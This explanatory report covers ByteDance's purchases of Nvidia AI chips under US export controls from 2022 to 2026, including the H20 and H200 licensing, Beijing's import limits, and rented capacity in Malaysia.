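# ByteDance's chip purchases and US export controls on Nvidia hardware

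## ByteDance's Nvidia purchases and the chips made to fit US rules

ByteDance, a privately held Chinese technology company best known for the short-video apps Douyin (in China) and TikTok (elsewhere), is one of the largest Chinese buyers of AI chips from the US company Nvidia. AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks; Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs). Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls and grants export licences, which permit particular sales of controlled items. ByteDance has responded by buying the weaker versions Nvidia designed for China, using chips in other countries, and turning to Chinese suppliers and a chip of its own.

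ByteDance needs chips to train AI models on data and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Its video feeds require both, because a neural network ranks candidate videos for each user and engineers keep retraining it on what people watched. The video app Douyin still brings in most of the company's revenue, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays figures from the US outlet The Information. ByteDance also runs Doubao, one of China's most widely used AI chatbots, and sells models and computing to other businesses through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. The same report puts ByteDance's net profit margin at about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, down from 26% in 2023, and attributes the fall mainly to AI spending.

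### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China only if it crossed two lines at once. One was the speed of its links to other chips: the law firm Covington (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, with effect from 21 October. The other was computing power, and here the limit was 4,800 on a scale that BIS later named total processing performance, or TPP:

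TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The formula multiplies by bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Halving the length typically doubles the speed, so the product stays about the same. The operation count uses the chip's theoretical peak, excluding the doubling that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros.

Nvidia's A100, the main chip used for AI training at the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% over the limit, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, which gives 15,824, and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second. The rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep the computing power and slow the links. It cut them to 400 gigabytes per second in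 modified versions of the two chips, the A800 and H800. The H800 was therefore legal to sell in China with more than three times the rule's limit on computing power.

Slow links matter for training because a large language model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split it across many chips, which must exchange partial results. The heaviest exchanges come from tensor parallelism, in which several chips share one matrix multiplication. Engineers usually confine it to the chips inside one server, where the links are fastest, but Nvidia slowed these links. A chip loses time only when it has to wait for data, though, and good software can have it compute something else during the transfer.

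ByteDance had become good at using its chips efficiently by the time the A800 and H800 were on sale. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system with which the company trains its language models. The system breaks large multiplications into small pieces and sends the results of one piece while the chip works on the next. It also fetches data early and replaces some of the model's standard steps with ones that need less computation. On 12,288 GPUs, with a model of 175 billion parameters, training used 55.2% of the chips' theoretical peak performance, against 41.2% with Megatron-LM, the open-source framework on which the team had built. Training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 1.75 days instead of 2.37. The software thus raised utilisation by a factor of 1.34, which is worth about as much as a third more chips. ByteDance made the comparison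 itself, using a version of Megatron-LM that was already some months old.

Jiang and colleagues also report that in September 2023 ByteDance's largest cluster for language models had more than 10,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and the A800. The company was also building large clusters of the newer Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800. They do not say which versions these were.

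### The 2023 rule and the H20

BIS closed the gap a year after the first rule. Effective 17 November 2023, it replaced the old test, including the link speed criterion, with two simpler paragraphs (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The new test uses TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS added the density measure to stop manufacturers from getting round the TPP limit by selling several small, efficient chips, each under the limit, to do the work of one large one.

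For chips meant for data centres, the stricter paragraph covers those with a TPP of at least 4,800, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A milder paragraph covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For the milder group, BIS created an exception that lets exporters ship if they notify the agency and it does not object within 25 days. Otherwise, licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. BIS also applied the controls to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a ByteDance subsidiary could not avoid them by ordering from another country.

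The A800 and H800 both failed the new test. Nvidia's answer was the H20:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,400 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,100 |

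The computing and memory figures for the A800, H800 and H20 match those ByteDance's engineers list in *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The TPP column is the second column times 16. The densities use the silicon areas Nvidia gives for the A100 (826 square millimetres) and the H100 (814 square millimetres), and the H20 is a cut-down H100 on the same silicon.

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or just over 1%, below the 2,400 line. Its density of 2.9 is also below the 3.2 limit, but only because the chip has so much silicon. With the same TPP and less than 740 square millimetres of silicon, it would have been dense enough to fall under the controls. Link speed and memory speed no longer counted, so Nvidia restored the links to the H100's 900 gigabytes per second and fitted faster memory than the H800 had. The H20 stayed outside the controls until April 2025, when the US government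 began to require a licence for it.

### Why a weak chip was still worth buying

The H20 is a poor chip for training. Training processes many tokens at once, so its speed depends mostly on arithmetic, and it takes 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800. To match the peak of the 12,288 Ampere GPUs in the MegaScale test, ByteDance would need about 3,900 H800s or about 25,900 H20s. More chips also mean more communication and more breakdowns (the system in *MegaScale* had to repair and restart one production run more than 100 times over several weeks). The H20's lower price doesn't make up for its slower arithmetic. By the relative prices in Zhu and colleagues' paper, an H800 cost 2.9 times as much as an H20, so a unit of arithmetic cost about 2.3 times as much on the H20.

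To generate text, a language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each. Operators therefore batch requests so that each read of a parameter serves many users' tokens.

Arithmetic becomes the limit when the number of tokens in a batch reaches the chip's computing power divided by its memory speed, because each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token. For the A100, Zhu and colleagues divide 312 trillion operations per second by 2 trillion bytes per second to get 156 tokens. The same division gives about 288 for the H800 and only 36 for the H20. With smaller batches, the processor is partly idle while it waits for data from memory.

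Many modern models make large batches harder to reach because they are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called "experts". Zhu and colleagues use the example of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model that sends each token to two of eight experts. With 156 tokens in the batch, each expert sees 39 on average, and the A100's utilisation in that step falls to 25%. On an H20, 39 tokens are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. By the same idealised calculation, the H20 would finish the step nearly twice as fast as the A100 and about 10% faster than the H800, which has 6.7 times the H20's computing power.

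The H20's advantage is even greater in the model's attention step, which processes the conversation so far. Each user's conversation is different, so the chip must read a separate store of intermediate results for each one, and batching does not help. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of this step, and the H20 offers 3.4 times as much bandwidth per unit of price as the H800.

*MegaScale-Infer*, a paper by ByteDance's engineers, proposes a way to use the H20. It splits the model between two groups of chips, one for attention and one for the experts, and passes small batches back and forth so that neither group sits idle for long. In one test, H20s handled attention while the experts ran on L40S chips, also made by Nvidia, which have slower memory but much cheaper arithmetic. Throughput per unit of cost was up to 1.86 times that of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software, running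 on H20s alone. On a second cluster, of only Ampere GPUs, throughput per GPU was 1.90 times TensorRT-LLM's for the largest model and 1.28 times for two smaller ones. The test requests came from ByteDance's real traffic, but the models were open ones or scaled-up variants, and the Ampere cluster had just 64 GPUs. The paper is therefore good evidence of what ByteDance knew how to do with an H20 by April 2025, but it reveals little about how many the company owned.

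The links between the Ampere GPUs ran at 400 gigabytes per second, which is the speed of the A800, not the A100. The L40S, at 5,792 (362 × 16), is over the 2023 limit. ByteDance may have bought its L40S GPUs before the rule took effect, or may run them outside China, but the paper gives neither a date nor a place.

### How much ByteDance has bought

ByteDance does not have to publish accounts, and Nvidia does not break out its sales to the company. For the years before 2025, the most reliable figures are the chip counts in ByteDance's own papers, which cover only a single cluster or training job. So the count of more than 10,000 Ampere GPUs in September 2023 is a minimum for the company's total at that time. *ByteScale* (2025), a ByteDance paper on training with very long texts, gives a similar figure of more than 12,000 GPUs in its title.

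A South China Morning Post report, relayed by Rajan for Reuters on 31 December 2025, estimated ByteDance's 2025 spending on Nvidia chips at roughly 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion). It said the company planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) in 2026 if Nvidia could sell its H200 in China. The H200 is a full-strength Hopper-generation chip, far more powerful than the H20. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Many outlets have since repeated the figures, and Tom's Hardware presents the 85 billion as money ByteDance "spent", but its figure comes from the same newspaper story. The American Bazaar, which also retold the story, kept the warning that the 2026 budget could change.

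The Information reported that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, citing three people with direct knowledge of its purchases. The report said the company was stockpiling them because it feared Washington might suddenly cut off supply. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had rejected a six-month delay to the 2022 export controls partly because it expected Chinese buyers to use the time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

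The figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile. The Financial Times reported a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan of capital spending that year, and The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, which relays that report, puts spending on AI processors at 85 billion yuan. City AM's *TikTok owner eyes $23bn AI spend amid Nvidia chip uncertainty* gives a consistent share of around half for advanced chips. But this total for chips from all suppliers is lower than the South China Morning Post's figure for Nvidia chips alone. Either one of the two is wrong, or they describe different drafts of the budget. The same 85 billion yuan also appears in one account as Nvidia spending in 2025 and in the other as spending on all AI processors in 2026, which is suspicious.

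| Period | Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | More than 10,000 Ampere GPUs | Chips in the largest language-model cluster | ByteDance's engineers (Jiang and colleagues) |
| 2025 | About 85 billion yuan | Spending on Nvidia chips | South China Morning Post, via Rajan; unverified |
| 2026 | About 100 billion yuan | Planned spending on Nvidia chips, if H200 sales go ahead | South China Morning Post, via Rajan; unverified |
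| 2026 | 85 billion yuan | Planned spending on AI processors | Press account of the Financial Times report (The Standard) |
| October 2026 | More than 3 million cards, over $35 billion | Orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together | Two unnamed people (Reuters) |

The 2026 plans are also out of date. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the total had risen to more than 200 billion yuan, with a proportionally larger share for Chinese chips. Beijing had not yet allowed companies to import the H200 then, so the condition attached to the 100 billion yuan was still unmet. By September the company was discussing spending up to $70 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026). That is about three times the plan of the previous December. We can't infer Nvidia's share from the larger total, which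 also covers buildings, memory and other suppliers' chips.

Orders can differ even more from what a company receives. The latest large figure comes from Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The three companies ordered about 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, cards for professional desktop computers that the export rules still allow, at about $11,400 each. Nvidia has told customers that it cannot guarantee to fill the orders, and one source said that buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for all three companies combined, worth roughly $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Buyers who expect rationing also have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the orders probably overstate demand as well. Commercial deliveries should start in the first quarter of 2027 (Stan, *Nvidia blames “outdated”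 curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, 2026). The companies want the cards mainly for inference, which is also why the H20 was attractive.

Reports of ByteDance's H200 purchases show a similar gap. The Standard reported that ByteDance would buy 20,000 of the chips at about $20,000 each if the sales win approval. That comes to $400 million, under 3% of the 100 billion yuan in the other report. Both figures could be right if the smaller is a first order and the larger is a year's budget.

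ByteDance did not respond to Reuters about the RTX PRO 5500 orders, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026), and it did not comment on the profit figures either. Such silence is routine for a private company and neither confirms nor undermines the numbers.

ByteDance has also rented Nvidia's best chips from the US cloud company Oracle, The Information reported, and a spending total may or may not include such capacity outside China. Two employees told The Information that Chinese regulators had blocked the company from putting Nvidia chips into new data centres. This left idle part of the stockpile that ByteDance had built up in China in anticipation of US restrictions.

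## The H20 and H200: decisions in Washington and Beijing, 2025 and 2026

From mid-2025, ByteDance needed the consent of two governments to put new Nvidia AI chips into a data centre in China. The US government could refuse an export licence, and the Chinese government could tell companies not to buy, import or install the chips.

### The H20 licence and the 15% arrangement

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing six days later. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, neither of which counted under the 2023 rule. The government said it was worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

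Nvidia first estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion, for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy. It recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter ended 27 April. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the requirement took effect, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

Washington reversed course in July, when Nvidia announced that it was applying for licences again and that the government had promised to grant them. In August President Donald Trump confirmed that the US government would take 15% of the revenue from sales under these licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

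Nvidia had very little H20 revenue to share. Its H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter ended 26 October 2025, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter of the April restriction. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

### Beijing's instructions to buyers

Beijing had begun discouraging purchases almost as soon as Washington relented. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

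Security was probably not Beijing's only motive. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in a television interview that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found the remarks insulting. In September the newspaper reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card designed for China. US rules allowed the card, so only Beijing was blocking these purchases.

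In November 2025, The Information reported a ban on Nvidia chips in ByteDance's new data centres. The ban went further still because it also affected chips the company already owned.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. In his social media post, which ArcaMax quotes, Trump promised that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America".

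On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with computing power (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and a memory speed of 4,800. The MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's US rival AMD, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200, are well over the limits.

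An exporter also has to certify several things about each product and buyer:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of its shipments for use in the United States.
- The sale will not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test the chips there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
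- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- The sale does not breach the existing bans on military users and uses.

BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States. A shipment directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200, still faced a presumption of denial. The chips therefore had to enter the United States first, where the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff. This was legally safer than the 15% arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

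The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in China than for the same chips in its own data centre abroad.

### The dispute over ByteDance's licence

The administration became willing to license Nvidia's chip sale to ByteDance about two weeks before 4 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), which relays a Reuters report from one unnamed source. But Nvidia had not accepted some of the conditions, including a draft requirement to screen customers, which was meant to keep the chips from China's military. On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's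 *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Screening is a bigger burden for ByteDance than for a company that uses all its chips itself, because ByteDance rents out computing through Volcano Engine. Under the January rule, the application must list remote users in China and seven other places, and the receiving site must limit cloud services, including training and inference, to prevent unauthorised access. ByteDance might have had to disclose cloud customers to a foreign government, depending on how BIS applied these terms.

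ByteDance had a chance to comment on the Commerce Department's proposed conditions. On 2 December 2026 four members of Congress questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), a syndicated Reuters report, describes the committee's summary of his testimony. According to the summary, the department sent the conditions to Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for feedback. The companies sent edits, and Teter then joined a call with US agencies to explain their position.

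It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the changes, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance's unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：阿里、字节曾向美方提供英伟达芯片销华条件修改意见* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the department replied that licensing officials routinely discuss proposed conditions with individual applicants, and that the final conditions were detailed and strict. That explains the talks with Nvidia, the applicant, but leaves unclear whether officials expected Nvidia to pass the draft on to the buyers whose conduct the conditions were supposed to control. The committee has released a summary but no transcript, so ByteDance's actual edits are not public.

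### What Washington approved

By May 2026 the US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, according to earlier reporting cited in Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The quantities became public on 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) cites a BIS summary dated 11 May. Exporters had asked to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China since December, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives matching rounded totals.

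The 50% cap may explain part of the gap. To ship everything they had requested, Nvidia and AMD would have had to ship about 6.9 million of the two chips for use in the United States. Even the approved number requires nearly 1.8 million.

The committee singled out four buyers: Tencent and its subsidiaries with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, although some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Press accounts of the records give no figure for ByteDance. Its allocation, if BIS had approved one by 11 May, is part of the other 607,868 chips. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments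 Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reports that Washington had cleared selected companies for up to 100,000 H200s each. That limit seems inconsistent with Tencent's 150,000 unless it applied to each subsidiary, so it is weak evidence of ByteDance's allocation.

BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped" in its decision records. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

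### What reached ByteDance

Chinese approval came later and covered far fewer chips. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told ByteDance, Alibaba, the AI developer DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story citing that report, says the total could be fewer than 200,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of what BIS had approved. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

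In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. TechRepublic's account and *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) both rely solely on that story. But in November a person familiar with the matter also told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

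Ten thousand H200s are enough for large-scale training. Their combined peak arithmetic speed is about 2.6 times that of the 12,288 GPUs in ByteDance's MegaScale test. For Tencent, though, the delivery was only about 7% of what BIS had approved.

China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, decides on H200 server orders case by case, and Beijing has told companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but the city is outside the mainland's customs border, so companies can take delivery there without importing the chips into the mainland. Engineers on the mainland can use them over a network.

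Hong Kong has little data-centre capacity for the H200s. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage there by November. Each draws about 700 watts, so running them all would take about 420 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. The city's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, most of which is presumably already in use.

Most of the stored chips were probably still unsold. The Financial Times had estimated in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s made mainly for Chinese customers. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chip sales to China for the quarter ended 25 October 2026. That would be around 120,000 chips at about $20,000 each, the price The Standard reported for ByteDance's order.

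Weak demand does not explain the pile. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The huge orders for the weaker RTX Pro 5500 also suggest strong demand.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her announcement came one day after Washington issued new rules on Chinese companies' remote access to chips.

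| Period | Washington | Beijing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 and granted none | No known ban on buying the H20 | Washington |
| August to December 2025 | Offered H20 licences for 15% of sales | Discouraged H20 purchases, stopped RTX Pro 6000D orders and kept Nvidia chips out of ByteDance's new data centres | Beijing |
| January and February 2026 | Willing to license ByteDance, on terms Nvidia disputed | Had not opened the way for H200 imports | US terms, with Chinese permission also missing |
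| May to July 2026 | Had approved ten buyers | Withheld large-scale import approval | Beijing |
| August to mid-November 2026 | Licences available | Let in about 10,000 chips per company and steered most of the rest to Hong Kong | Beijing |
| From 17 November 2026 | Had issued new remote-access rules | Still withheld large-scale approval | Nvidia's halt, with Beijing's limits still in place |

The H200 licences therefore had much less effect on ByteDance's supply than one would expect from the number of approvals. Even if Washington had approved all 3.4 million chips, ByteDance would probably have received the same 10,000 by August.

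### The argument over licensed sales

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling to China. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Supporters of exports argue that sales pay for research and development in the United States, and that foreign developers who build on American chips and software stay dependent on them. Lutnick made the second point more bluntly in his remark about addiction. BIS also justified the January rule on national security grounds, and said the rule's conditions should stop China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States.

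Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thinks the military risk outweighs all this. In the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, he says AI chips already drive events on the battlefield and shape decisions about nuclear weapons, and he calls it "nonsensical" to give China any advantage. Two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, also stressed the chips' military potential when they demanded the licence records, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Meeks's office.

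A broader objection to the sales concerns the AI race. After a classified briefing in April 2026, Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had "strengthened America's advantage". The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) does not include the evidence for this conclusion. At a January hearing, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down the fear that China is about to take the lead but still warned against giving it more access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

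Congress and the White House also disagree about who should decide on chip exports. In December 2025, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 is sold to an adversary, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). His committee advanced the bill in January by 42 votes to 2. By then, the bill would have let Congress block such exports and banned Blackwell sales for two years, as Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would weaken Trump's position against China.

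Nvidia's licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in one quarter, only about half of what it had earned from the H20 in the quarter when Washington restricted that chip. At 25%, the US government's share would be at most around $600 million.

The argument about dependence is harder to judge. Beijing evidently takes it seriously, since it limits H200 imports to reduce reliance on US technology. But those limits also stop the policy from working as its supporters intended. If Chinese companies may use the H200 only for training and must use domestic chips for inference, their developers will have to learn both systems anyway.

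The best public evidence about military use is the identity of the buyers. BIS approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list, and The News International reports that a blacklisted university with ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October. That purchase is evidence against the licences only if the chips came through a licensed sale. They may not have, because small quantities also reach the mainland through intermediaries. None of this shows that ByteDance has used its chips for military work.

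The broader objection depends on the number of chips. The 879,868 approved chips have at least as much arithmetic capacity as 5.9 million H20s and would have greatly increased China's supply. ByteDance received roughly 10,000, with the capacity of about 67,000 H20s. That is enough to help it train better models but far too little to meet its overall demand for computing.

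## Nvidia chips that ByteDance uses outside China

ByteDance's largest reported source of restricted Nvidia chips is in Malaysia, where one project is supposed to give the company access to about 36,000 B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These would have about eight times the arithmetic capacity of the roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in China. But ByteDance would rent them from another company, and until November 2026 US rules treated renting very differently from buying.

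### Why ByteDance could rent what it could not buy

US export controls apply mainly to goods that are moved or transferred to someone else. An exporter may need a licence to ship a chip to another country, and the new owner may need one to re-export it or transfer it to someone else. A company that rents computing power never receives a chip. It sends its data and programs over a network to a data centre, where chips run the programs, and gets back the results, such as the parameters of a trained model.

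BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley infers that a data centre could lawfully serve customers in countries where shipping the same chips would require a licence.

The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' purchases abroad, so a non-Chinese company had to own the chips. 황 (2026) notes in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* that licence requirements also covered AI training for some military and intelligence purposes. Many in Washington saw ordinary commercial rental as a gap in the law, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict it.

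Renting chips becomes much like owning them when a cloud company builds a facility for one customer. The cloud company still owns and runs the chips, but the customer may use the whole site and cover most of its cost through a long contract. The customer then gets nearly all the benefits of ownership, though it cannot take the hardware away. BIS wrote its 2009 opinion before anyone rented AI chips by the tens of thousands.

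Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into China without a licence, and it was illegal all along. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Megaspeed used to buy capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, which also serves ByteDance. Bridge told lenders in February that the cloud provider Zenlayer had replaced Megaspeed. Sharing a supplier with Megaspeed is not evidence that ByteDance smuggled chips, and Dina's article does not accuse it of doing so.

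### ByteDance's reported capacity abroad

The Oracle rental that The Information reported was for chips in the United States, so it involved no export. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres run by foreign companies. 황, who relays that report, attributes Malaysia's appeal partly to cheap land and power. Malaysia has drawn nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

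A single chip rental can involve several companies. A data-centre operator provides the building, power and cooling. A cloud company, often called a "neocloud" if it specialises in AI, buys the chips, installs them there and rents them out. ByteDance uses Malaysian facilities belonging to Bridge, an operator owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital. Another operator, DayOne, is ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, according to 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026).

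Neither relationship shows how many Nvidia chips ByteDance uses. TikTok also needs ordinary servers to store and deliver its videos, so a large lease could cover few AI chips.

The Aolani Cloud project is the only one of these with a reported chip count. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, says that Aolani, a Singapore-based company, will buy the hardware from Nvidia and run it in Malaysia, although the headline names ByteDance as the buyer. ByteDance will get access to about 36,000 B200s and plans to use them for AI research and development outside China.

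The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 per chip, which presumably includes servers and networking. It is less clear who would pay. Engadget also says ByteDance plans to put in the $2.5 billion, which would be consistent with Aolani owning the hardware if ByteDance pays in advance or through rental fees. Aolani has also sought a $480 million loan, which would cover less than a fifth of the cost.

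Aolani told Reuters that it follows all applicable export rules and that ByteDance will be one of many customers. At the time, though, it had only about $100 million of hardware, equivalent to roughly 1,400 B200s at the same price. Unless it finds other customers of similar size, the project will look more like a facility built for ByteDance than a general cloud service.

Nvidia defended the arrangement by saying that the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", and that it reviews every cloud partner before supplying it. Its description of the rules agrees with Wiley's reading of the law at the time. The law has since changed, and it isn't known how many of the 36,000 chips Aolani had installed before the change.

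### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for chips going to a Chinese company's own site abroad.

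A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP, the computing-power measure from the earlier rules, added up over all the chips concerned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains how the count works:

- Linked data centres count as one if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
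- A later change of use counts too. An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before it uses them to take a Chinese customer over the threshold.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not remove them from the controls, however small their share of its value.

The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through an intermediary. According to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), the rule presumes that a supplier knows of the prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it.

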